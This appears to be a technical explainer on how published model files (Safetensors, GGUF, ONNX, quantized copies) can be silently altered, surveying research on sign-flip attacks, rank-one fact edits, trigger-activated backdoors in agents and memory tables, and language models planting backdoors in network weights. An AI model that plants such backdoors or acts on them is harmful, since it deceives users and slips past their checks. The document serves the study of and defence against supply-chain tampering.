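# Silent weight changes, NaN values and numerical drift in published machine-learning models

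## What a published model consists of and where it can be changed

A trained machine-learning model consists of a very large set of numbers and a much smaller set of instructions for using them. Many developers publish both as files that anyone can download, convert and run. The company Hugging Face hosts the best-known public collection of these files, with a repository for each model. A *model artifact* is the whole set of files that make up one published model.

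Volunteers and companies convert, compress and repost model artifacts, and users keep local copies for months. At any of these points the contents can change, through an attack or an accident, and the new file can have the same name and size as the old one. A *silent modification* is a change that a particular observer fails to detect: a person reading the file listing, the program that loads the model, a benchmark, or a user reading the model's answers. A change that is silent to one observer may be obvious to another. For example, a model with damaged weights might load without error and then produce gibberish.

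### The parts of an artifact

The weights, or parameters, take up nearly all of the space in a published model's files. They are the numbers that training adjusted, and the files store them as tensors, which are arrays of one or more dimensions. Each tensor has a shape and a name that identifies its place in the network (for instance, the query matrix of the tenth attention layer).

The configuration is a short list of settings: the number of layers, the number of attention heads, and a few constants. One constant is the base frequency of RoPE (rotary position embedding), a scheme many language models use to represent each word's position in the text. With a different configuration, the same weights compute a different function or fail to load.

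Language models also need a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer splits text into short pieces called tokens and assigns each an integer, because the network works only on numbers. It also defines special tokens, such as the end-of-sequence token, at which generation normally stops. The chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja, that arranges the system instructions and the user's messages into the format used in training. Some artifacts also contain a computation graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output. If there is no graph, the software that loads the model supplies the operations, choosing them by the architecture name in the configuration.

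### Three file formats

Safetensors is a common format for weights on Hugging Face. According to its documentation, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and two offsets marking where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the data. A loader can check the offsets against the shape and number type. For example, a 16-bit tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 has 4,096 numbers, so its offsets must be 8,192 bytes apart. The format also bans duplicate names and gaps between one tensor's data and the next. These rules do not restrict the values of the numbers, and Hugging Face warns that the library does not check them, so a file may contain NaN ("not a number", a marker for an undefined result) and infinities.

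GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers, and of ggml, the library beneath it. It stores the entire artifact in one file. According to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, the file begins with four identifying bytes, a version number and two counts. Next come a list of named metadata values, an entry for each tensor with its name, dimensions, number type and offset, and finally the tensor data. The metadata include the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary, the special tokens and the chat template. The file contains no computation graph, which the specification leaves to a future version. Under the specification, the tensor data should be "close or identical" to those in the original model, and the metadata should record any deviation. A loader that has only the GGUF file cannot check either condition.

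An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) model also includes the graph. Each node in the graph names an operator, its inputs and its outputs, and the weights are stored as named tensors called initializers. Someone who edits an ONNX file can therefore change the calculation as well as the weights. ONNX files use an encoding with a size limit of 2 GB, so large models keep their weights in a second file, and the main file points to them by location, offset and length. According to ONNX's *External Data*, only the location is compulsory. A checksum of the second file is optional, and if the publisher omits it, someone can rewrite the weights without changing a single byte of the main file.

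Files in pickle, an older format, can run arbitrary code when a program opens them. That danger is serious but separate from altered data, the subject here.

### How a file stores a number

Most published weights are floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. Each has a sign bit, an exponent that sets the magnitude, and a significand that holds the digits. For ordinary values the number equals (−1)^sign × significand × 2^(exponent field − bias), where the bias is a fixed constant that allows negative exponents. The significand always begins with a 1, so the file leaves that bit out and keeps only the fraction after it. The highest exponent pattern is reserved for infinity and NaN. Three formats matter most:

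| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Stored fraction | Bias | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16, which Google designed for neural networks, has the range of FP32 in half the space but is less precise. Higham's *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) gives its precision as about three decimal digits, compared with about four for FP16 and eight for FP32, and notes that the format contains only some 65,000 different numbers.

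The effect of flipping one bit in a two-byte BF16 weight depends on which bit flips. For example, a weight of one third is stored as the nearest BF16 value, 0.333984375, with a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 01111101 (125, so a factor of 2⁻²) and a fraction field of 0101011. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to 0.33203125, a difference of about 0.6%. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.333984375, and flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 1.1 × 10³⁸.

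A model with 8 billion parameters in BF16 takes up 16 GB. Changing one weight alters at most two bytes and leaves the file size, tensor names, shapes and offsets unchanged. Rewriting every weight could leave them unchanged too.

### Quantization

Many users cannot fit 16 GB in their computer's memory, so they run a quantized copy, which stores each weight as a small integer. A scale converts these integers back into real numbers, and llama.cpp keeps a separate scale for each short run, or block, of weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), which evaluates these formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, explains that smaller blocks usually get a better fit because a scale has to span the range of all the weights that share it.

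The simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, groups 32 weights into a block of 18 bytes, according to docs.rs' *Module quant_std*. Two bytes hold the scale *d* as an FP16 number, and the other 16 hold 32 integers *q* between 0 and 15. The loader computes each weight as *w* = *d* × (*q* − 8). If *d* is 0.01, a weight of 0.028 rounds to 3 × 0.01, so the file stores *q* = 11 and the loader returns 0.03. A weight of 0.033 is also stored as 11, so the difference between the two weights is lost in conversion.

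The scale takes up extra space. Eighteen bytes for 32 weights is 4.5 bits per weight, and *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025) gives the same figure, along with 8.5 bits for the 8-bit version, Q8_0. An 8-billion-parameter model would shrink from 16 GB to about 4.5 GB if every tensor used Q4_0. The newer K-quants add another level of blocks. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes blocks of 256 weights, which llama.cpp divides into smaller blocks with their own scales.

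Quantization also changes how many weights a small edit affects. A BF16 file stores each weight in two bytes, but a Q4_0 file uses a two-byte scale for every 32 weights, so doubling one scale doubles all 32.

### From training to loading

The weights are first stored on the developer's own machines, where training software writes them to disk at intervals. The publisher can put anything into the files it releases. An insider with access to the training cluster or the release scripts can also alter the files before anyone outside has seen them. A later comparison with the publisher's copy will then find no difference, because that copy contains the same alteration. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short description of this class of attack, lists insiders as one route, along with compromised components in the supply chain, unauthorized access through stolen credentials or weak isolation, and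 tampering while software builds or packages the model.

The model can next be changed at upload. An intruder who has stolen the publisher's password or access token can replace a file in the official repository, under the official name, and users who fetch the latest version will receive the replacement.

Then someone converts the model, often someone other than its developer. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), whose developers converted their own fine-tuned version of InternLM2.5-7B, describes the usual routine: a script from llama.cpp, or a free service on Hugging Face's site, turns the PyTorch weights into a GGUF file, quantization reduces most tensors to 4 bits and some important ones to 6, and the result is uploaded to Hugging Face as a new repository. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without the usual refusals, found that other parties repackaged each original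 2.4 times on average, but unevenly. One account, huihui-ai, had 192 originals, from which others had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each. These figures cover one class of model and may not hold for the rest, though repackaging itself is widespread.

A redistributor can tamper with the weights at this stage and attribute every difference from the original to compression. An honest redistributor can also use a faulty converter that puts a tensor in the wrong order, drops a setting or mishandles a new architecture. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about quantized language models in public registries that do not work. It cites GGUF conversions of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, from four accounts. A user who searches for that model by name has to choose among them, probably by download count.

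Mirrors hold further copies of the files. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has its own registry, and many companies keep an internal store so that their servers don't need to reach the public internet. A mirror's administrator, or anyone who breaks into it, can change the files it serves. A mirror may also hold an old version long after the publisher has fixed a fault.

The last steps take place on the user's side. The download can stop early, or the data can be corrupted on the way to the disk. The client software then caches the files and reads them from there each time the model starts, perhaps for months. A check made at download cannot detect later changes to the cached copy, which a failing disk can corrupt and an intruder or another user of a shared server can overwrite. Errors can also occur during loading, when the program copies the weights into memory and may convert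 them to another number type. A faulty memory chip can flip a bit in the loaded weights while the file on disk stays intact, so examining the file will not reveal the error.

### Tampering, corruption and conversion

Three kinds of change can occur along this path. Tampering is a deliberate change that someone makes without authority or conceals from the model's users. Corruption is accidental damage from failing hardware, an interrupted transfer or a bug. Legitimate conversion deliberately and openly rewrites the weights in another format, which can alter every byte. These definitions depend on who made the change and why, which the bytes do not record.

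The same two bytes in a published model can result from an ordinary format conversion, a memory fault or an attack. Suppose a developer holds a weight of one third in FP32 and converts the model to BF16, which discards the last 16 bits. Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* explains that Google's TPU chips round to the nearest value in this conversion. Rounding would give 0.333984375. A converter that cuts the bits off, a method Higham also mentions, would give 0.33203125. A memory fault or an attacker could produce that second value by flipping the last bit of the rounded copy.

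Conversion can also erase the traces of an earlier change. If someone alters a weight in the original from 0.028 to 0.033, and the block's scale stays at 0.01, the Q4_0 copy comes out the same as before. In practice some traces remain, since an attacker will usually change many weights and some will cross a rounding boundary. An honest conversion can also change a model's behavior. In guidance reported by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that compressing or merging a model can weaken its built-in safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks.

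Anyone who has the original model, the converter and its exact settings can rerun the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a tool for GGUF, ggufpacker, that stores the conversion as a recipe and verifies that different machines can derive the same file from it, bit for bit. Most downloaded files come with no such recipe. GGUF metadata can record the source repository and who quantized the model, which helps users find the original, but anyone who edits the weights can also change those fields.

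## How weights can be edited without visible change

Few people who download a model compare its weights with the publisher's. They rely on weaker checks: whether the file has the right name and size, whether the model loads, whether its benchmark scores match the published ones, and whether its answers seem sensible. A model with edited weights can pass all of these checks.

### Four observers

A different observer examines each kind of evidence, and each observer uses only a small part of the information in the artifact. An edit is silent to an observer if it leaves that part unchanged or changes it no more than the observer would accept as normal variation.

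The file listing and the loader are the easiest checks to pass, because overwriting weights in place doesn't change the file names, the file sizes or the layout that the loader verifies.

A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, can miss an edit that doesn't change the model's outputs on those inputs, or one whose effect is too small to separate from chance. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 87% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so a drop of three points could easily be due to chance.

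Ordinary users read answers to their own prompts and seldom know what the original model would have answered, so they will notice gibberish but probably not a wrong date.

A slight loss of arithmetic skill may lower a model's benchmark score without any user noticing, while a user who knows a subject may spot a falsehood about it that no benchmark covers.

### Three classes of edit

An edit to a model's weights can be written as δ = θ′ − θ, where θ is the list of original weights and θ′ is the edited list. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) sorts attacks on stored weights into three classes by the form of δ. It describes the first two with norms, which measure the size of δ.

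A *sparse* edit changes few weights, by any amount. The L0 norm measures this by counting the nonzero entries of δ, the vector of weight changes. A *dense* edit, which Duan and colleagues call continuous, changes many weights slightly. Limiting the L2 norm, √(Σδᵢ²), restricts the total size of the edit, and limiting the L∞ norm, the largest |δᵢ|, restricts the change to any single weight. A *structured* edit makes coordinated changes to a group of weights, such as a layer or a channel (the weights that produce one of a layer's outputs). No norm defines this class, because it depends on which weights change together.

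The norms can rank the same two edits differently. Adding 0.0001 to every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model gives an L∞ norm of 0.0001 and an L2 norm of about 8.9. Adding 8.9 to one weight gives about the same L2 norm, but an L0 norm of 1 instead of 8 billion.

The number format limits how fine a dense edit can be. Near one third, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.002 apart, so adding 0.0001 and rounding gives back the original weight. Near 0.01 they are only 0.00006 apart, and the same addition survives. A very small dense edit to a BF16 file therefore reaches only the smaller weights. (Someone can also use changes of this size to store hidden data in the low-order bits, with no aim of altering the model's behavior.)

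Ordinary training can also change nearly every weight in a model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to sort news articles into four categories, which changed more than 99.99% of its weights. They then trained the model on poisoned examples that taught it to choose "Sports" whenever a certain word appeared. This second round changed 99.84% of the weights, and the model then put all 1,710 test articles containing the word under Sports. Its accuracy on normal articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.02%. Someone who knew only how many weights each round had changed could not have identified the malicious one.

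### Rewrites that leave the function unchanged

An edit can change nearly every byte of a layer without changing what the model computes, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

In a network with one hidden layer, *y* = W₂φ(W₁*x* + *b*), the activation function φ acts on each neuron separately. Each row of W₁ contains one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ contains its outgoing weights. If someone swaps two rows of W₁, along with the matching entries of *b* and columns of W₂, the output is still the sum of the same terms, in a different order.

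Some networks also allow rescaling. The common activation function ReLU returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* therefore cancel out. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.5, an outgoing weight of 0.8 and no bias turns an input of 2 into 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. With *c* = 4, the weights become 2 and 0.2, and the result is still 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

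Duan and colleagues give the general form of such edits. Let P reorder and rescale a layer's output channels, and let Q do the same for its input channels. The new weights are W̃ = PWQ⁻¹ and the new bias is b̃ = Pb. If the neighboring layers are changed to match, each layer undoes the reordering and rescaling of the one before. They prove, block by block, that the new block's output equals the old one's, apart from the order of the channels. They use such rewrites, with a secret key, in a defense called PARDEF.

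The rescaling has a limit, which the paper also states: it cannot pass through an activation function that lacks the property φ(*cz*) = *c*φ(*z*). Many language models use SiLU, defined as silu(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here silu(1) is 0.73 and silu(2) is 1.76, which is not twice as much. Reordering still works, and so does part of the rescaling. In the usual language-model design, each neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector *g*, an up vector *u* and a down vector *d*. For an input *h* the neuron's activation is

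*a*(*h*) = silu(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*),

and it adds *a*(*h*)*d* to the layer's output. The up vector enters only through multiplication, so one can double *u* and halve *d* without effect. The same trick fails for *g*.

A harmless reordering of a layer's neurons can change the weights more, measured by L2 norm, than setting them all to zero. The squared distance between two weight vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. If the neurons in a layer are roughly unrelated, the dot products are near zero, and moving every neuron to a new position gives the weight change δ a norm of about √2 times that of the weight matrix. Setting the whole matrix to zero gives δ a norm equal to that of the matrix.

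This edit is silent to all four observers (the listing, the loader, the benchmark and the user). The names, sizes and shapes are the same, and the answers differ at most through rounding, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. The edit is obvious to anyone who compares the bytes with a reference copy. It would be among the most conspicuous edits if silence were defined by how much of the file had changed, rather than by observer.

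Reordering a model's neurons preserves the function it computes, but someone could use it to hide a small harmful edit among billions of other differences. Reordering can also affect later quantization. In Q4_0, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, and reordering the neurons changes which weights in the down matrix share a block. Two files that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after quantization.

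### Edits that break the model

Changing two bits can ruin a large model. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) studied flips of the sign bit, which turn a weight *w* into −*w*. They assumed an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no training or test data. In the stricter version, the attacker cannot run the model at all. In the other, the attacker can run one forward and one backward pass on random input.

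A standard approximation explains why some flips do far more harm than others. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The slope there is close to zero, so changing one weight by Δ*w* raises the loss by about ½*H*(Δ*w*)², where *H* is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A sign flip changes the weight by −2*w*, so the loss rises by about 2*Hw*², which grows with the square of the weight. In most of the models tested, flips in early layers also did more harm than flips in late ones, perhaps because every later layer processes the error.

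Galil and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Flipping the signs of two weights, one in an expert in layer 1 and one in an expert in layer 3, reduced the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 78% to 0%. The altered model repeated a stock sentence about helping with the solution. Galil and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, spread the corrupted values from the tokens that those two experts process to other tokens.

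Other models were harder to break. The most effective attack needed 4 flips to remove 95% of Qwen3-4B's original accuracy, and 17 to do the same to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Random flips did much less damage: Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27, and Nemotron Nano went from 94% to 92% after 100. In the image classifiers, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. A stray memory fault in a single sign bit would therefore probably go unnoticed by all four observers and do no harm. Flips in the exponent, even random ones, are far more destructive.

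The targeted flips don't show up in the file listing or when the model loads, since −*w* is as valid a number as *w*, but they do show up in benchmarks and in use. The paper calls its attack stealthy because few bits change and the victim will struggle to find the cause of the failure, even though the failure itself is noticeable. A victim who downloaded the file might well blame the converter or their own settings.

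The language-model tests used only 50 questions from one benchmark, MATH-500. That is enough to establish a fall from 39 correct answers to none, but the difference between 94% and 92% is a single question. The tests also provide little evidence about milder failures, though an example from the vision experiments suggests that these can occur. After one flip, the image model Mask R-CNN still traced the outline of a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label. A user who saw only such well-formed output would have less reason to suspect the file.

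### An edit to one fact

An attacker who wants people to keep using the model needs a narrower edit. The company Mithril Security published an early demonstration, PoisonGPT, in 2023. According to Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *Lazare, veni foras*, researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it stated a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

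The edit was a rank-one change to a weight matrix, W′ = W + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors. It can alter every entry of the matrix, yet two short lists of numbers determine it completely, which makes it a structured edit. For an internal input *k*, the edited layer returns

W′*k* = W*k* + *u*(*v*·*k*).

If *v*·*k* is close to zero, the layer behaves as before. If *k* is the model's internal representation of a particular subject, *v*·*k* can be large. The layer then adds *u*, which pushes the answer toward the falsehood. The edit is narrow to the extent that *v*·*k* is large only for that subject.

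The benchmark result is expected, because if one question in a 1,000-question test were about the altered fact, the score would move by only 0.1 percentage points. The listing and the loader had nothing to detect either. Of the four observers, only a user who asked about the subject and already knew the answer could have caught the change. The demonstration showed that such a file could be made and distributed, but it tested only one falsehood in one model, so it does not show how often the method succeeds or how cleanly it works on the larger models people use today.

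### Edits that wait for a trigger

Anyone who asks the model about an altered fact can discover the change. A backdoor is harder to find by chance, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft designed Lazarus, a backdoor for AI agents, which are language models that operate a computer by writing commands. A surrounding program runs any command the model writes in the right format, so the attacker only needs the model to produce one short, exact string, called the payload.

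Lazarus depends on neurons that the model hardly uses. The last gated layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for terminal work, has more than 12,000 neurons. The paper calls a group of them dormant if switching the group off barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. The measure of change is the KL divergence, Σ*p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after. It is zero when they are identical. Switching off 128 well-chosen neurons kept the average divergence below 0.001, both in Nemotron and in the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

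The edit gives a few of these neurons new gate, up and down vectors. On ordinary text, *g*·*h* is strongly negative, so silu(*g*·*h*) is close to zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the trigger is present and the model has produced the payload up to a certain point, *g*·*h* becomes positive, and the neuron's down vector raises the score of the next payload token. Each payload token takes about one neuron, and the Nemotron edit used seven. If the model's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, which is typical for its size, the edit changes 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights, or roughly 0.001% of the total.

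In the experiments, the payload was a harmless command that printed a marker. The trigger was either a fixed sentence in the user's request or a common string that appeared while the agent worked. Zeng and colleagues first fitted the seven neurons on only 23 recorded sessions, seven of them with the trigger. For each kind of trigger, the edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of more than 1,000 triggered test sessions. It never did so in the more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger.

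Those tests replayed recorded sessions and supplied the correct earlier payload tokens at each step. In a further test, Nemotron wrote its own text for at most two responses, and the success rates were 98.9% and 98.7%. The backdoor with the common-string trigger also produced the payload in sessions without a trigger, but only in 0.14% of them, about three out of 2,169.

With more training data, the edit changed the model's behavior on ordinary text less. Increasing the data from 23 sessions to 2,405 reduced the KL divergence on ordinary text from 0.018 to 0.0022, while the success rate for the common-string trigger rose only from 98.8% to 99.7%. By a standard inequality, the average difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of next tokens is at most √(KL/2), which is about 9.5 percentage points with 23 sessions and 3.3 with 2,405.

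The results on Qwen3.6-27B were weaker. Six edited neurons produced the payload in 51.0% of triggered sessions after fitting on 23 examples, and in 83.7% after fitting on 2,393. These figures do not match the paper's abstract, which calls Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable". They also do not prove that Qwen resists the attack better, because the Qwen tests included an agent program that had not appeared in the training data, while the Nemotron tests used a single agent program throughout. On validation sessions closer to the training data, the same kind of Qwen edit succeeded 98% of the time. The gap might come from the model, the harder test or both, and no experiment in the paper separates them.

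A related experiment suggests that the format matters. Different agent programs require different syntax around a command, so the researchers fitted one edit of 60 neurons in Qwen to 15 formats. The edited model produced the complete string in 75% of triggered tests with one familiar program, 26% with another and 40% with a program whose format was new. In 88 of the 96 failures with the second program, the model got the command right but the surrounding syntax wrong.

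The team tested whether benchmarks would reveal the edit by running the original Qwen and two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, with no trigger present. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the original solved 65.8% of attempts and the edited versions 65.4% and 65.8%. On AIME 2025, the original solved 61.7% and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, the original scored 46.6% and both edited versions 42.0%. Each model attempted each of the 88 tasks once, so the difference is 41 successes versus 37, and the standard error of a single score is about 5 points. The edit may have made the model slightly worse, but a user who saw 42.0% instead of 46.6% would have no good reason to suspect tampering.

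A Lazarus edit therefore doesn't show up in the listing or the loader, barely shows up in these benchmarks, and isn't visible to a user until the trigger appears. Some of the tests used triggers so common that a user would soon encounter one. The trigger string for Qwen was "django", the name of a popular web framework, which the team chose because it occurred in about half of the agent sessions. A real attacker would presumably prefer something rarer. The tests also didn't run a complete attack, with an agent that acts freely and a payload that does damage. Comparing the edited model with the original would expose the edited neurons immediately, and a detector that the team trained on Lazarus edits found most of them without the original.

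Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, put a backdoor in a newer part of the language model. Some recent models have a large table of learned values in addition to the main network, or backbone. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model fetches. Further weights, called the fusion parameters, transform the fetched values and compute a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the result enters the model's calculation. The trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens, so it fetches the same rows every time.

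Their main target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters that appeared in August 2026. They changed only its fusion parameters, which occupy six tensors and number 32.8 million, or 0.019% of the model. The backbone and the 51-billion-parameter table stayed as they were. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when they contained a meaningless trigger string, and the researchers trained a separate version for each of two sets of such requests:

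| Share of requests with harmful compliance | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Edited model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Edited model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o judged the answers. A person then reviewed all 165 answers that the edited models gave with the trigger present and disagreed with two verdicts. The version trained on AdvBench also worked on HarmBench, with a success rate of 45.0% with the trigger and 2.5% without it, so it had not merely memorized its training requests.

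The edited model would pass a safety test that did not include the trigger. Without the trigger, it complied with one HarmBench request, while the original complied with two. On 100 ordinary factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, the edited model got 84 right and the original 87, a difference that chance could easily explain. That small sample is the only evidence on everyday use, and the paper includes no tests of how the edit affects long conversations or programming.

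The researchers used a much smaller model, with 14.2 million parameters, to check that the backdoor worked through the table. The edit succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs in that model. Replacing the fetched values with the original ones reduced the success rate to 0.15%, and closing the gates over the trigger reduced it to 0.32%. The researchers did not repeat these interventions on the large Qwen model, so its backdoor may work somewhat differently.

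Changing only a small or well-separated set of weights does not guarantee that the change will go unnoticed. In another experiment, the team attached a memory table to an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained only the added part, which produced a much more noticeable backdoor. The model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also with 23.9% without it, which an ordinary safety test would probably catch.

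BadEngram is a problem for anyone who checks only part of a model. Someone who compared the whole backbone and the table with a trusted copy would find no difference. The paper assumes that the user's software accepts the altered file and does not examine how an attacker might get past a check of the complete artifact.

Lazarus and BadEngram both place the new behavior where ordinary inputs will barely activate it, and most tests of a model consist of ordinary inputs. A benchmark with ten times as many questions would measure the model's general ability more precisely, but would still miss a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

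### Edits written by language models

Attackers have needed considerable expertise to make such edits, but that may be changing. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.5, found the core idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026, though people then spent months developing and testing it.

Wang and colleagues studied how well language models could plant a backdoor in a trained network using only its weights. They gave five models the weights and a plain-English description of the backdoor. The models could inspect and change the weights, but they had no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute gradients, the slopes that guide normal training. The researchers tested the edited networks afterward and did not share the results with the models.

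The backdoors targeted three models. The first, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, was meant to answer "0" whenever a white square appeared in the lower right corner. The second, ResNet-18, sorts small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and was meant to answer "airplane" when a similar square appeared. The third, the news classifier based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, was meant to answer "Sports" if an article ended with the word "flag".

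GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded on all three, and every triggered test input was assigned to the chosen class. In the digit network it changed six of about 235,000 weights, and accuracy on normal images remained at 94.99%. Six were probably enough because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame. The corner pixels are nearly always black, so weights that respond to them have almost no effect on normal images. In the news classifier Astra changed 119,300 weights, about 0.02%, and accuracy went from 94.79% to 94.50%. In ResNet-18 it changed 83,407 weights, or 0.75%, and accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%.

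The other four editors were less reliable. All five planted the backdoor in the digit network without affecting its measured accuracy, but the results for the larger targets varied widely:

| Editing model | Weights changed, digit network | ResNet-18: trigger success | ResNet-18: normal accuracy | News classifier: trigger success | News classifier: normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
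| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

The number of changed weights was a poor predictor of whether an edit would go unnoticed. DeepSeek's edit to ResNet-18 changed only 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four edits that worked, but did the most damage. Accuracy dropped by more than 22 points, and the network classified 24% of normal non-airplane images as airplanes. Any benchmark would reveal this damage. Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier, but the edited model behaved almost identically to the original and had no working backdoor.

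Astra's results show that an attacker with write access to a file no longer needs data, training hardware or specialist knowledge, at least on small targets. The largest target was a classifier with half a billion parameters that chose among four labels, and the trigger word always appeared in the same place. None of the editors had to plant a behavior in text that a model writes freely, as Lazarus and BadEngram do. The researchers lacked complete records of the editing attempts, so the 100% figures describe only the edited networks they tested, not the chance that a new request would succeed.

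## Changes to configuration, tokenizer and computation graph

A model whose weights all match the publisher's can still behave differently if someone has edited its chat template, tokenizer, configuration, computation graph or sampling settings. Between the request and the answer, the weights are used in only one step, when the network computes a score for each possible next token. A sampling rule then picks a token, and the tokenizer converts it back into text.

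### Settings that load with the wrong value

A model usually fails to load if a wrong setting contradicts the shape of a tensor. For example, the loader reports an error if the configuration gives a layer's width as 4,000 but the file contains a matrix 4,096 wide.

However, two wrong settings can together produce the expected matrix shapes. Attention splits each internal vector among several heads, which compare tokens separately. Suppose a model has vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 query heads and 8 key heads. Each head handles 4,096/32 = 128 numbers, so the key matrix produces 8 × 128 = 1,024. If someone changes the settings to 16 query heads and 4 key heads, a loader that calculates head size by division gets 256, and the expected key output is still 4 × 256 = 1,024. Every shape matches, so the model loads, but it splits its vectors in the wrong places.

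Other settings are constants that affect only the calculation, so a wrong value doesn't cause a tensor shape mismatch. For example, many language models divide each internal vector by √(*m* + ε), where *m* is the mean of its squared entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changing ε does more harm when the vectors are small. An increase from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ makes almost no difference if *m* is 1, but shrinks the result by 26% if *m* is 10⁻⁵.

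A wrong number type can pass the loader's size check. FP16 and BF16 both use two bytes per number, so someone can relabel a BF16 tensor as FP16 in a Safetensors header without changing the length of the tensor's data. The two bytes that represent 0.333984375 in BF16 represent about 1.667 in FP16. If every weight were misread this way, the model would load and probably produce gibberish. A milder error is to keep the correct label but set the software to calculate in FP16. The weights then convert almost exactly, but any intermediate result too large for FP16 becomes infinite.

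A size check catches some errors in quantization metadata but misses others. A Q4_0 block takes 18 bytes and a Q8_0 block takes 34, so a loader that checks sizes will reject a Q4_0 tensor labeled Q8_0. The loader also subtracts an offset from each integer. This offset is always 8 in Q4_0, but some other formats store it in the file. If such a file stored 7 instead of 8, every weight would increase by one step of the scale (from 0.03 to 0.04 in the earlier example), and the file would still pass the size check.

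The sampling defaults apply when users don't choose their own. One of them, the temperature *T*, divides the scores before the software converts them into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and the best one scores 2 higher, its probability is 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. Raising the default would make answers more erratic, but it wouldn't change the result of a benchmark that always takes the highest-scoring token. A wrong end-of-sequence token would be easier to notice. If it were set to the period, for example, every answer would stop after one sentence.

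### A changed rotary base

RoPE encodes a token's position by splitting the *d* numbers in a head into *d*/2 pairs and rotating each pair. It rotates pair *i* of the token at position *m* by the angle *m* × *b*^(−2*i*/*d*), where *b* is the base. For two tokens at a distance *D*, the rotations of pair *i* differ by *D* × *b*^(−2*i*/*d*). If the two tokens' pairs have length 1 and pointed the same way before the rotation, they contribute the cosine of this difference to the attention score.

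Suppose a model with *d* = 128 was trained with a base of 500,000, but a converter drops the setting, so the loader uses 10,000, a common default. For pair 32, the exponent is −1/2, so the angle per token becomes 1/√10,000 = 0.01 radians instead of 1/√500,000 ≈ 0.0014 radians.

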